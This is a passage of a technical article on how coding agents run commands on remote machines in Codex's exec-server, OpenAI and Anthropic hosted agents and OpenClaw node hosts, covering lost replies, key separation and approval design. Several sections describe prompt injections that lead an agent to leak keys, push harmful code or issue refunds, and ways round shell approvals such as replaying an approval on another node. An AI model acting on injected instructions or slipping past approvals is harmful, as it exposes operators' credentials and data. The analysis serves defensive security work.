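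Suppose Ana runs the harness on a Mac, where `HOME` is `/Users/ana`, and sends commands to a Linux server whose account uses `/home/deploy`. If the model requests `cat ~/.pgpass` to check a database login, the shell looks in `/Users/ana`, which doesn't exist on the server. The agent may conclude that there is no login file and try to create one. A wrong `PATH` can be harder to notice. If it lacks the folder with the server's newer Python, `python3` may start an older version, and the tests fail even though the code is correct. Some login shells reset `PATH`, so the fault could appear on some servers but not others.

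Forwarding environment variables could also disclose secrets, since developers often keep database passwords and cloud keys in them. A remote process could read any forwarded variables, and so could the host's administrator. If the agent ran `env` to investigate the strange behaviour, the values would go to the model too. Codex could filter variables before sending them, so the exposure depended on the operator's settings. OpenAI's description mentions no leaked credentials. In the OpenClaw flaw described earlier, SSH passed variables on only with a further setting, whereas Codex put them directly in the start request.

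After the fix, the harness sends a rule called `envPolicy`, and the executor applies it to its own environment. The `env` field now only adds to the result, and the harness uses it to send session-specific values, including the conversation's identifier, network proxy settings and a marker for the sandbox.

The executor's own environment variables now need the same care. If an administrator starts the exec-server from a terminal where a production password is set as a variable, commands can inherit it unless the policy removes it. The README's list of fields leaves out `envPolicy`, so a developer who writes a client from that list alone would have to build a suitable environment for the remote host.

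Codex made the same kind of mistake with shells, looking for the remote machine's shell on the harness's machine. A June change, quoted on the page for richardopenai's *[codex] Trace exec-server JSON-RPC requests* (2026), stopped this, and remote commands now have to use the shell that the remote environment reports. Another June change lets Codex load `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for agents, from a remote machine with a different operating system.

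### HTTP requests from the executor's network

Network addresses can also mean different things on the two machines. A company might run an MCP server at `http://localhost:9000` on the remote host or at an address inside its private network. If the harness makes the request, `localhost` refers to the operator's laptop, and the private address may not work.

In April 2026, OpenAI therefore added a method that has the executor make HTTP requests for the harness. The executor returns ordinary responses whole and sends streamed ones in pieces, in order, as they arrive. The developers chose general HTTP over a special method for MCP, so the executor needs no tool-specific logic. They also connected the harness to MCP servers that the executor starts as local processes. In Hermes, such servers stay on the agent's machine even when the shell commands run elsewhere.

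The host's administrator can read any access token that the harness includes in these requests. The method also gives the harness access to services that are otherwise reachable only from the remote host. For example, many cloud machines have an internal address where any program on the machine can get temporary credentials. OpenAI describes checks on the request method and on whether the address uses HTTP, but these don't restrict the destination, so network rules around the executor have to.

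### A migration and a lost reply

Suppose the agent has written a migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents. This one converts the totals in the invoice database from euros to cents by multiplying each by 100. The harness sends `process/start` to run it, but the Wi-Fi drops before the harness receives an exit code.

If the request never arrived, the totals are unchanged. If the script had already finished, they are in cents, and only the confirmation is missing. If the script was still running, the result depends on the database. In the version described in the README, the exec-server ends all of a connection's processes when that connection closes. But killing the script doesn't necessarily undo its work, because the database may have already saved the changes from some statements and may finish the current one after the script ends.

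The harness can't tell which of these cases occurred from the broken connection alone. A response to `process/start` would show that the script began, and an exit message with code 0 would show that it finished without reporting an error. Without the exit message, the outcome is unknown. Until a change on 20 April 2026, OpenAI's client made up a server error for a call that was pending when the connection broke. It now reports the call as closed. This is more accurate, because a server error could suggest that the exec-server had received the request and failed to carry it out. The client also refuses new operations on the broken connection.

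An obvious next step for the model is to repeat the command. If the migration runs twice, an invoice for 119.00 euros becomes 1,190,000 cents instead of 11,900. The exec-server rejects a `processId` it already knows, but in the version the README describes, identifiers apply only within one connection. After reconnecting, the harness can send the same request with the same `processId` and start the migration again.

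Two migrations can even run at once. The exec-server can end the first only after it detects that the connection has closed, which may take minutes if a laptop disappears from the network.

Logs can help an operator find out later what happened. richardopenai's pull request proposes attaching a trace identifier to each request, which would make it easier to match the harness's record of a call with the executor's. These records could confirm that the request arrived, but the operator would still have to check the database to see whether the totals changed.

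### Commands that are safe to repeat

A command is safe to repeat if running it twice leaves things as they would be after one run. Programmers call this property idempotence. It depends on the whole command and on what has happened in between:

| Command | Effect of a second run |
| --- | --- |
| `cat src/invoice.py` | None, although the contents may have changed |
| `mkdir -p reports` | None, because the folder already exists |
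| `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | Usually none, unless the tests change shared data |
| `mv draft.csv final.csv` | Usually an error, because the first run moved the file |
| `echo "rate=19" >> settings.txt` | A duplicate line |
| A script that sends reminders to customers | A second email to everyone |
| The migration to cents | Totals 100 times too high |

If the reply to the first `mv` is lost and the agent runs the command again, the resulting error may mislead it into thinking the move never worked, even though the first run succeeded.

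The file operations vary in the same way. Reading a file or listing a folder is harmless. Writing a file's complete contents again gives the same file but would erase any change a colleague made in the meantime.

An agent can look at the data before repeating a command. For the migration, it could check whether a known invoice has a total of 119.00 or 11,900. A more reliable method is to make the database refuse the second run:

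```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO applied_migrations (name) VALUES ('totals_in_cents');
UPDATE invoices SET total = total * 100;
COMMIT;
```

If the table allows each name only once, a second attempt fails at the `INSERT`, and in a database such as PostgreSQL the totals don't change. If the first run is still in progress, the second waits for it to finish or fail. Because the database saves the record and the new totals together, it doesn't matter which reply got lost. Many migration tools keep a table like this, but an agent's one-off script may not.

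### Resumed sessions since June 2026

From version 0.142.0 (22 June 2026), exec-server processes should survive temporary disconnects, according to the release notes quoted in *Session Resilience at Last* (2026). The README's rule that a closed connection ends its processes is out of date for these versions. If the Wi-Fi returns quickly, the migration can keep running, and the harness can reconnect and collect the exit code.

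Resuming a session creates a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose the harness sends `y` in reply to a program's prompt to confirm deleting a folder, and the connection drops before the response arrives. If the harness sends `y` again, the program may read the second `y` as the answer to its next prompt.

The developers dealt with this in pull request 28895, also quoted on richardopenai's page, by requiring every `process/write` to include a `writeId`. After reconnecting, the harness resends the write with the same identifier. The executor remembers which identifiers it has accepted for each process and doesn't pass the same bytes on twice. The developers were mainly concerned with MCP servers on the remote host, because a failed write used to make Codex close its connection to a server that was still running.

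In remote mode, the connection's address can expire during an interruption. With a related change, Codex gets a fresh signed address for each new connection and tries once more if the service rejects the old one.

These changes help only when the connection breaks while the programs at both ends keep running. If the remote machine restarts, the process is lost, and presumably the executor's record of accepted writes is too, so the migration's outcome is as uncertain as before. A `writeId` also doesn't help if the program receives an instruction once and then crashes halfway through it.

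The article also describes Codex reconnecting to an MCP server and repeating the failed request, which could mean paying twice if the tool makes a payment. But its source for this is a user's report that the feature is missing, whereas the pull request describes only writes that the executor can recognise as duplicates. The article adds that the public documentation doesn't give the number of retries or the delays between them, so operators can't easily work out how long an outage a session will survive. OpenAI was still improving reconnection in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

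### OpenAI's self-hosted sandboxes

OpenAI also uses the exec-server in a service where the operator doesn't run the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* says that a customer's application sends tasks to OpenAI, which runs the Codex harness and passes its tool calls to a sandbox. OpenAI also hosts the model weights. The customer can use a sandbox provided by OpenAI or supply their own, which may be a laptop, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic offers a comparable choice with Managed Agents.

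OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets out the steps for connecting a sandbox. The application creates a session and receives an environment ID and a connection address. It passes both to the sandbox, along with a key, and starts `codex exec-server` there. The executor registers with OpenAI and opens a WebSocket. The agent can begin once the executor is connected and the user has sent a task.

All of these connections go outward from the sandbox to two OpenAI hosts, so the customer doesn't have to open a port to the internet. This makes the service easier to use inside a company network. But the commands come back over the connection the executor opened, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't block them. OpenAI still receives the contents of any file the agent reads.

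OpenAI also says that the customer's application manages the connection but doesn't forward each command. The application therefore can't inspect commands on their way to the sandbox. Customers can turn on automatic review, which applies a policy that limits writing to the workspace and restricts network access. This works only if the container lets Codex create its own sandbox inside it. OpenAI recommends separate environments for separate users or workloads, because agents that share one can read the same files and credentials.

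The customer is responsible for preserving files. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, a session can continue after its environment is gone. If the agent corrects `src/invoice.py`, the container then fails, and the application starts a new one from the original image, the conversation still includes the correction but the file contains the old code. The application needs to restore the workspace, or the agent may continue as if the correction were still there.

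### Two keys

The service uses two keys with very different powers:

| | Application key | Environment key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variable | `OPENAI_API_KEY` | `CODEX_API_KEY` inside the sandbox |
| Location | The customer's application, outside the sandbox | The application or provisioning service, and the sandbox |
| Permissions | Managing sessions, calling the model and, if needed, managing vaults | Connecting environments |
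| Type of credential | Includes the inference credential | Execution credential |

OpenAI warns that code the agent writes can read the environment key. A prompt injection that gets the agent to run `env` could therefore expose that key, but not the application key, which stays outside the sandbox.

The separation fails if someone puts the wrong key in `CODEX_API_KEY`. Blaxel, a company that hosts sandboxes, won't start a sandbox if the two keys are identical, but that comparison alone would miss a different key with equally broad permissions.

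### A stolen environment key

OpenAI limits the environment key to connecting environments, so a thief can't use it to call the model, create a session or read a vault. A thief also can't use it to send commands to the customer's sandbox, because the key authenticates the executor, which receives commands from the harness.

A thief would benefit most from the stolen key by posing as the customer's executor. This also requires an environment ID and a connection address, which OpenAI sends to the application when a session begins. Code that stole the key from inside a sandbox can probably find both, because they are in the command that started the executor. For other sessions, the thief would have to get the IDs elsewhere, perhaps from the application's logs.

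A thief with all of this could start an exec-server on their own computer. OpenAI's instructions don't specify whether the service would accept this false executor while the real one is connected, but the thief could wait for the connection to drop. If the service accepted it, the false executor would receive the agent's commands and the contents of any files the agent tried to write. It could return invented test results or text with injected instructions. Noise might not prevent this, because a thief who can register as the executor may also be able to register a new encryption key.

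The key could affect more than the sandbox it came from, because a customer can use one key for many sessions, as long as it belongs to the same project and the same user or service account as each session. A company that runs agents for several clients could give each client a separate project and key, so that a key stolen from one client's sandbox can't be used for another's. It could also limit each sandbox's outgoing traffic to the hosts it needs, which makes it harder to send a stolen key elsewhere. If a key leaks, the company can revoke it without replacing the application key.

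## Approving a command for one particular machine: OpenClaw node hosts

In OpenAI's self-hosted sandboxes, the customer's application can't inspect commands on their way to the machine that runs them. OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose SSH flaw came up earlier, can check commands on the machine where they run. It splits the agent into a gateway and one or more nodes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway receives messages, "runs the model" and routes tool calls, while a node host runs the shell commands and enforces the approvals for them. The gateway is therefore the harness, and the node host is the executor. "Runs the model" means that the gateway calls the model, whose weights can be at a provider or on the operator's own hardware.

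A node connects outward to the gateway over a WebSocket. It receives a command with its working directory and environment variables, and returns the output and exit code. The gateway receives messages from chat services such as Telegram and calls the model, so a node that only runs commands doesn't need the inference credential.

### Pairing a node

Suppose Ana runs a gateway and wants it to use two servers, `build` for tests and `billing` for the live invoices. On each server she starts the node program, which identifies itself with its own cryptographic key. For each node, she then approves two requests on the gateway. The first admits the device. The second appears when the node next connects, and it lists the commands the node offers. None of those commands work until she accepts them. If the node later offers more commands, she must approve those too.

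The permission she needs depends on what the node can do. OpenClaw's *Nodes*, an older page of the documentation, lists the scopes, which are named permissions attached to a gateway login. Approving a node without commands requires `operator.pairing`. Approving one with commands such as reading a phone's location also requires `operator.write`, and approving one that runs shell commands requires `operator.admin`. A colleague who only has the scopes for adding phones therefore can't add a server for the agent to run commands on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that the gateway enforces scopes for each method and gives operators and nodes separate roles.

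As a shortcut, an administrator can create a setup link that works once, expires after ten minutes, and approves both the device and its first list of commands, including shell commands.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, everyone who can log in to the gateway is a trusted operator, and pairing a node with the gateway makes them trusted operators of the node too. The document describes approvals as protection against accidents, "not a per-user auth boundary". A client that pairs its server with Ana's gateway is therefore trusting everyone who can operate that gateway, not only Ana.

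### Full access without asking

Two settings on the node control which commands it runs. The `security` setting can be `deny`, `allowlist` (only listed programs) or `full`. The `ask` setting can be `off`, `on-miss` (ask when a command isn't on the list) or `always`. The defaults are `full` and `off`, so a newly paired node runs any command its account can run, without asking anyone. Hermes Agent is more cautious, since it reviews dangerous-looking commands before sending them over SSH.

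If full access is too broad, OpenClaw tells users to change these settings before using a setup link. This is easy to miss, and the example settings file in *Exec approvals* could confuse readers further because it shows `deny` and `on-miss`. The page also gives two different defaults for when a command needs approval but no one can be reached to give it. The command is refused in one place and run in the other, so an administrator should set this explicitly.

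The gateway has its own `security` and `ask` settings, and whichever is stricter, the gateway's setting or the node's, applies. If Ana sets `ask` to `always` on `billing`, the node still requires approval for each command, even when the gateway's settings would allow it.

The gateway sends each request for approval to Ana's web interface, the Mac app or a chat channel. By default, a Slack chat that can give the agent commands can also approve them with `/approve`, so the person who asked for a command may also approve it. This is fine for a personal assistant but a weak control in a team. On Discord and Telegram, only listed approvers can approve commands.

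### What an approval has to fix

Suppose the agent wants to test the monthly closing of the accounts on `billing`. It proposes `python3 close_month.py --dry-run` in `/srv/invoices`, and Ana approves it. Her approval is useful only if the command that runs is the one she saw, in the circumstances she assumed:

| What must stay the same | What could go wrong | How OpenClaw fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
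| Arguments | Without `--dry-run`, the script changes real accounts | Stores the exact arguments |
| Working directory | The same file name leads to a different script in another folder | Stores the resolved folder and checks it again before the run |
| Environment | A variable makes Python load a different library | Binds variables sent with the request and removes many risky ones |
| Executable | `python3` starts a different program | Stores its full path where applicable |
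| Machine | The command runs on a server with other data | Stores the node's identifier, since version 2026.2.23 |
| Script | Someone edits `close_month.py` after the approval | Binds one file, where it can |

Before asking Ana for approval, OpenClaw prepares a record called `systemRunPlan`. Once she approves, the gateway forwards this stored plan to the node. If a program has meanwhile changed the command, folder or session in the original request, the change has no effect.

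Environment variables can change what a program does without changing the command. clawssh, for example, uses `NODE_OPTIONS` to load its own code into Claude Code. An attacker could use the same variable to add code to an approved command. OpenClaw nodes therefore remove `NODE_OPTIONS`, `PYTHONPATH` and many similar variables, and ignore any `PATH` that comes with the request. When the command starts a shell, as `bash -c` does, the node lets through only a short list of harmless variables, mostly for language and colour.

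The check on the executable has a smaller gap. OpenClaw describes pinning the executable's path, which stops `python3` from resolving to a program in another folder. It doesn't describe checking the program's contents, so a Python upgrade between approval and execution would presumably go unnoticed.

### Scripts that load other files

For scripts, OpenClaw tries to identify one local file in the command and records its contents. If someone edits `close_month.py` after Ana approves the command, the node won't run it. The documentation calls this protection "best-effort" because a script can load other files. If `close_month.py` imports its tax rates from `rates.py`, someone could change `rates.py` after the approval and the node would still run the command.

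When OpenClaw can't find exactly one file to bind, it refuses the approved run. This affects commands that run a script defined in a project's package settings, and code passed directly on the command line. The documentation suggests a sandbox, a separate machine or an explicit allowlist for such work. Refusing is safer than running the command as if everything had been checked, but users whose ordinary commands keep failing may switch to the `full` and `off` settings, where OpenClaw skips the script check.

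Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often the problem with `rates.py` could arise. In 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file that an approved deployment, release or policy check would read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The figure doesn't apply to scripts in general, because all 20 cases involve a file that loads others, but it does show that binding one file is a poor check for deployment scripts, which are among the commands people most want to approve.

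Hossen proposes binding every repository file that the run is set up to read. Under this rule, a standing approval would have needed renewing on about one commit in ten. Listing those files is difficult. When Codex and Claude Code had to choose them, their records covered all the relevant files in 59 of 62 runs. But two of the three incomplete records left out every Terraform file for a deployment that uses Terraform to create cloud resources, and nothing in those records revealed the omission. Hossen concludes that the list should come from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs.

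Even a complete list of files leaves out other facts Ana may have relied on. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a payment for an invoice whose vendor is blocked after approval. The command and the files are the same, but the payment should no longer go ahead. The paper proposes an approval that works once and lapses if the target, the value or the relevant state changes.

### An approval for one server, reused on another

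Before version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw could request approval for a command on a node without explicitly binding the request to the node's identifier, `nodeId`. An approval for one node could therefore be valid on another node of the same gateway. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the flaw in advisory GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj, published on 2 March 2026.

Suppose the agent asks to run `rm -r /srv/invoices/data` on `build`, where the folder holds test data, and Ana approves. On `billing`, the same path holds the real invoices. In an affected version, someone could submit the request again with `billing` as its target. The command and folder would still match Ana's approval, which doesn't record that it was for `build`. The advisory doesn't explain how an attacker would submit the second request, but they would presumably need access to the gateway or influence over the agent.

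The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.22-2 and is rated medium severity, at 6.9 out of 10. That score is for an attack over the network that needs no login and has a limited effect on data integrity. In practice, the harm depends on the command. Reusing an approval for `ls` does almost nothing, while in Ana's case it would delete the firm's invoices. The flaw mattered only on nodes that asked for approval, because a node set to `full` and `off` would have run the command anyway. *Exec approvals* presents those settings as a newer default, so people on an older default may have been affected even if they had never changed their settings.

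The fix requires the `nodeId` in every approval request for a node, stores it, and rejects the command if a different node is about to run it. This doesn't by itself stop a second run on the same machine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of programs that run agents, found five where one approval led to two executions after the run's saved state was rolled back and resumed. The approvals had no expiry date or one-time number of their own. A second run of the migration from euros to cents described earlier would be as harmful as a run on the wrong server.

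### Other published flaws

The replay flaw was one of many. *ParseGap* (2026) counts 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways around shell approvals. OpenClaw accounts for 113, and ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, share the other 58. The total suggests that approvals for shell commands are hard to get right. OpenClaw's larger share doesn't show that it is that much less safe, because the number of advisories also depends on how many people look for flaws and how readily a project publishes them.

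A common cause is that one part of the program determines what the user sees and another determines what runs. *ASTELD* (2026), which includes a case study of OpenClaw, traces four flaws in its approvals to this kind of mismatch. In one, "always allow" applied to a wrapper, a program that starts other programs. For example, `nice` starts a program at a lower priority. A user who permanently approved `nice python3 report.py` could have approved any command run through `nice`. OpenClaw now saves the path of the inner program for wrappers it knows, and saves nothing if it can't identify that program safely.

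*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 fixed advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. Checking for changes just before a command runs would therefore have missed most of these flaws. The program also has to work out correctly what the user approved.

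### The right command on the wrong machine

A `nodeId` ensures that a command runs on the machine named in the approval, but the model may have chosen the wrong machine. Suppose Ana asks the agent to restart the invoice program after a test, and the model requests `systemctl restart invoices` on `billing` instead of `build`. If she approves without noticing the machine's name, the live service restarts because every field matches her approval.

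OpenClaw has several rules that make this less likely. According to OpenClaw's newer page on nodes, the setting `host=auto` never selects a node by itself. The user or the model has to ask for one, and while a sandbox is active, `auto` rejects even an explicit request from the model. If several connected nodes can run commands, someone has to name one or set a default. If the named node is offline, OpenClaw rejects the command instead of sending it to another machine.

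A command can still go to the wrong machine if the user hasn't set a default node. When a command uses `host=node` without naming a target, OpenClaw picks the connected node that can run commands, if there is only one. While `build` and `billing` are both online, Ana has to choose. If `build` goes offline, then going by the documentation, her next command without a target goes to `billing`. Setting `build` as the default prevents this, because OpenClaw then rejects the command until `build` returns.

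The `auto` setting can also cause the opposite mistake. According to *Exec approvals*, `auto` uses a sandbox when one is available and otherwise the gateway's machine. If the model doesn't specify a node, a command meant for `build` may run on the gateway, where OpenClaw keeps its settings and credentials. People who want commands to run on a node should make that node the session's default.

OpenClaw's confirmation dialog shows the host, the command, the folder and the executable's full path. For approvals in chat, the documentation mentions only the command text, so an operator should check that the machine's name appears there too. Similar names such as `billing-1` and `billing-2` are easy to confuse, and a person who approves many commands a day will probably read them less carefully. As a further safeguard, a destructive script can check the machine's name before it does anything else.

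Permanent approvals are safer in OpenClaw than in Hermes in one respect. Hermes saves a pattern without a host name, but OpenClaw keeps a separate list on each node, so "always allow" on `build` has no effect on `billing`. But the list contains program paths and doesn't restrict arguments. If Ana permanently allows `systemctl` so that the agent can check a service's status, the agent can also stop the service.

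A reconnection can also send a correct call to the wrong place. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested this with a tool that lists OpenClaw's tasks. A locally run model requested the list in an empty session, and then the researchers forced a reconnection that ignored which session the call came from. In all three runs, the call reached another session and returned that session's task. The call had no arguments, so comparing it with the original would have shown no difference. The mistake was harmless because the agent only read a list, but a command that deletes tasks would have deleted the other session's.

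### Approved calls and executed calls

Kim and Kang studied the same problem in MCP tools. When a model calls such a tool, it relies on a description of what the tool does, but the tool may change before the call runs. For example, if a call to create a repository doesn't specify its visibility, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If someone approves the call under 1.4.0 and an administrator then rolls the server back to 1.3.0, the same call creates a public repository.

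In a test through Codex, a model hosted by OpenAI called a tool without naming a recipient, because the tool's default recipient was the intended one. While each call waited for permission, the researchers changed the default. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient, even though Codex had kept the approved arguments exactly. The researchers timed the changes to cause this failure, so the test doesn't measure how often it happens in normal use, but it shows that storing the exact arguments isn't enough if the program that interprets them can change. OpenClaw's stored plans have the same limit, since they fix the path of `python3` but apparently not its version.

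Many agents don't yet prevent even the arguments from changing after approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* could test eight cases to see whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. AutoGen, a framework for building agents, ran exactly the code that the user had approved. In CrewAI, another framework, a later step could change arguments that an earlier step had approved. The audit tested the approval functions that come with each program, and developers can add stricter checks.

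### Checking on the node or at the gateway

The node is the best place to check facts about the machine. Just before a command starts, it can check which program `python3` refers to, where a folder's links lead, and whether a script has changed. It can also catch a request that the gateway has sent to the wrong place. Kim and Kang tested a similar check at the last step before a tool acts. It stopped all 20 approved calls that they had redirected to a different target, whereas all 20 took effect there without it. In their local setup, the check typically added about a third of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a model takes.

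The gateway has information that the node lacks, including the conversation, who made the request, and whether someone has since withdrawn an approval. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawn approvals with agents that fixed bugs and published the fixed code. When the publishing service checked only the code and its destination, all 12 publications went ahead after the approval was withdrawn. When it also checked the approval at the moment of publishing, none did. OpenClaw could get a similar effect if the node checked with the gateway again before starting a command, which would add another message. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service instead issues a short-lived, single-use permission, which the service that carries out the action uses up.

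A gateway check also keeps working if the node is compromised. An intruder who controls `billing` can switch off the node's approvals and run anything there, but can't make the gateway approve a command for `build`. Neither check shows whether a node has accurately reported what it ran.

OpenClaw uses both. The gateway has a policy on which commands a node may receive, and the node applies its own approvals. The two are not fully independent, because Ana can edit a node's approvals from the gateway. This is convenient for someone with ten servers, but an intruder who takes over the gateway can probably set `billing` to `full` and `off`, then send it any command. An optional setting also lets the gateway supply a list of programs that the node treats as allowed. OpenClaw recommends this setting only where both machines are under the same trust.

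The node's check therefore helps against mistakes and faulty requests but gives little protection against a hostile gateway. This matters little when Ana administers both machines, but a client who lends her a server needs a limit that she can't change from the gateway. The client can start the node with a fixed list of commands, presumably leaving out the one that edits approvals. The gateway can still run shell commands, so the client should also run the node under an account that can reach only the files and services the work requires.

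## The agent at the vendor, the commands at the customer: Claude Managed Agents

Ana administers both her gateway and her nodes. In Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness and hosts the model, but the customer can run the commands on its own machines. A customer that does this lets Anthropic's harness send commands to its machines and returns the output of every command to Anthropic.

### Why the harness left the container

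The original design kept file edits simple because the harness and the files shared a single container. But it lost sessions when containers failed, was hard to debug and didn't suit private networks. When a container hung, Anthropic's engineers could see only its event stream, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, they had to open a shell in the container, which also held the user's data.

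The container also held credentials that the code Claude wrote could access. An attacker who stole them through a prompt injection could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and give those sessions work. Anthropic therefore moved the harness and the credentials out of the container. It was reluctant to rely on the obvious remedy, issuing tokens with fewer permissions, because that means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving.

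### Recovery when one side fails

The new design has three parts: the harness, the sandbox where commands run, and the session, a log to which the harness only adds entries. Anthropic describes the calls that connect them:

| Call | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input) → string` | Runs a tool in the sandbox and returns text |
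| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches that session's log |

If a container fails during a command, Claude receives the failure as the tool's result and can try again in a new container. As with OpenAI's sandboxes, the new container may lack corrections the agent made to files in the old one. Anthropic saves a container's state when its session goes idle, so the saved state wouldn't include work done after that.

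If the harness crashes instead, a new one starts with `wake`, fetches the log and continues from the last event, so nothing in the old harness needs to survive. A crash can still leave the outcome of a command unknown. If the old harness had sent the migration from euros to cents but crashed before recording the result, the log would contain at most a call without a result. The new harness would have to check the database before repeating the migration, as Codex does after a lost reply.

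### Anthropic's latency figures

In the old design, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the repository, even if the agent never ran a command. Anthropic reports that removing this delay cut the median wait by roughly 60%, as mentioned earlier, and the 95th percentile by over 90%. Only the slowest 5% of sessions wait longer than the 95th percentile, so the sessions with the longest waits improved the most.

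These figures come from Anthropic, which later described them as results "in our testing". It didn't publish the times behind the percentages or the number of sessions. The percentages measure only how soon the reply begins. A session that needs a container for its first command still has to wait for the container to start, although some of the startup may now overlap with Claude's reasoning.

### Vaults and proxies

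Anthropic says the tokens are now "never reachable from the sandbox" where Claude's code runs. For MCP tools, a vault outside the sandbox stores the credentials. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives the call with a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault, and contacts the external service. The harness doesn't receive the credential either. Anthropic encrypts the stored secrets and requires a signed token to retrieve them, but its own systems must be able to decrypt them, so the customer is trusting Anthropic with these credentials.

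Command-line programs need another method, because many of them expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces vault storage for these variables and explains that the sandbox holds only a placeholder. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes out to a permitted domain. OpenAI uses the same method in its hosted sandboxes.

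If a credential is set to `unrestricted`, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the secret in requests to any host the sandbox is allowed to contact. An injected instruction could then make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would put the real key into the request. Limiting the credential's permitted domains to one service prevents this.

Even then, the key could leak through a service that stores text. Anthropic lets customers choose whether the proxy looks for placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. If it searches the body, the agent could write the placeholder into a page on a permitted note-taking service. Going by the documentation, the proxy would then replace the placeholder with the real key, and anyone who could read the page could copy it. If the service takes its key in a header, the customer can prevent this by turning off substitution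 in the body.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 test of the hosted sandbox, vault secrets stayed outside, but any process inside could read a token for the proxy that handles outgoing traffic. Anthropic's statement is therefore too broad if it covers every token. The proxy token was much less useful to a thief than a customer's credential, because the proxy rejected it when the testers tried it from another container. But it did reveal which hosts the sandbox could reach, and so where an attacker could try to send data.

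A vault also doesn't stop the agent from using a credential. If the proxy lets Claude issue refunds, an injected instruction can make Claude request one without exposing the key. Pluto Security found that, by default, the built-in tools ran without approval and with unrestricted network access, although MCP tools required approval. If a customer stores every key in a vault but keeps those defaults, the agent can still upload the files it works on.

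### Where the Git token is stored

Git, the program developers use to track and share code, saves the address of the shared repository in a setting called a remote. In its original engineering post, Anthropic writes that it uses each repository's token to copy the code when a sandbox starts and "wire it into the local git remote". Claude can then push and pull without handling the token.

This wording suggests that the token might be inside the sandbox. Git allows a remote's address to contain a password or token, which it saves as plain text in `.git/config`. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki interprets the post as saying that the token is embedded in the remote, but still concludes that code in the sandbox can't access credentials. If the token is in the address, code in the sandbox can read it by running `git remote -v`.

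Other Anthropic documents give a different account. According to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, Claude Code comes with reference material on Anthropic's interfaces. One file in that material, *Managed Agents*, states that the repository token is never in the container. When the agent runs `git push`, a proxy at Anthropic adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's June 2026 article also says that repository tokens are kept in a separate vault. The public guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains what the token is for but not where it is kept.

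The current service most likely stores the token at Anthropic, outside the sandbox. The engineering post may describe an earlier version, or a Git remote that points to the proxy. A customer can check by setting up a session with a temporary token, running `git remote -v`, and searching the sandbox's files and environment variables for the token.

Either way, the agent can push code if the token allows it. An attacker who injects an instruction could get the agent to push a harmful change to the repository without seeing the token. For an agent that only reviews code, the customer should create a token with read-only access to the repository.

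### A queue of work for the customer's machines

In May 2026, Anthropic began letting customers run the sandbox themselves. When an application creates a session, Anthropic puts it in a queue. The customer runs a worker, a program that checks the queue over outgoing HTTPS connections. The worker claims the session, downloads the agent's skills and memory, runs each tool call on the customer's machine, and sends the result back. If no worker is connected, the session stays in the queue.

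The setup uses three credentials. The customer creates sessions with a Claude API key, which it keeps on a separate machine. The worker uses an environment key to collect sessions from one queue and return results. Each piece of work can also include a secret for that session only, which the worker uses instead of the environment key.

Anthropic tells customers to keep the API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it there. The same reasoning applies to the environment key, but in the quickstart guide the user sets it as an environment variable on that machine before starting the worker. Even if the worker hides the variable from the commands it runs, a command running under the same Linux account can usually find it in the system's record of the worker's process. Daytona, one of the companies that host sandboxes for this service, advises keeping the environment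 key only on the machine that distributes the work. The sandbox then needs only the secret for its own session.

As with OpenAI's environment key, the main danger if the key is stolen is that someone could pose as the customer's machine. According to Daytona, Anthropic's key covers the whole exchange, including a session's event stream, so a false worker could claim a waiting session and also read the conversation. It presumably wouldn't have to wait for the real worker to disconnect, since a queue can serve several workers. The queue's statistics show how many workers are requesting work, so a customer who runs only one worker but sees two would have reason to revoke the key.

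The session secrets limit the damage somewhat. Anthropic's memory service rejects the environment key, so a thief can't use that key alone to read stored memories. But a thief who claims a session presumably gets its secret too. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace and environment for each group of users who shouldn't see each other's data.

### What the customer takes over

Anthropic's *Security model* divides responsibility for a self-hosted sandbox. Anthropic protects the sessions and queues, separates its customers from one another, and limits what goes into the agent's context. The customer is responsible for almost everything on its own side:

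| Area | Customer's responsibility | Limit of Anthropic's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox image | Remove unnecessary privileges and run tools under an ordinary account | Can't detect a tampered image |
| Network | Allow connections only to addresses the tools need | The customer's firewall decides |
| Environment key | Store it safely and replace it after a leak | Can notice unusual use, but can't know that someone stole it |
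| Tools | Restrict the folders and permissions they get | Can't isolate tools from one another inside the sandbox |
| Session content on the worker | Retain, redact or delete it | Can't enforce its own retention rules there |

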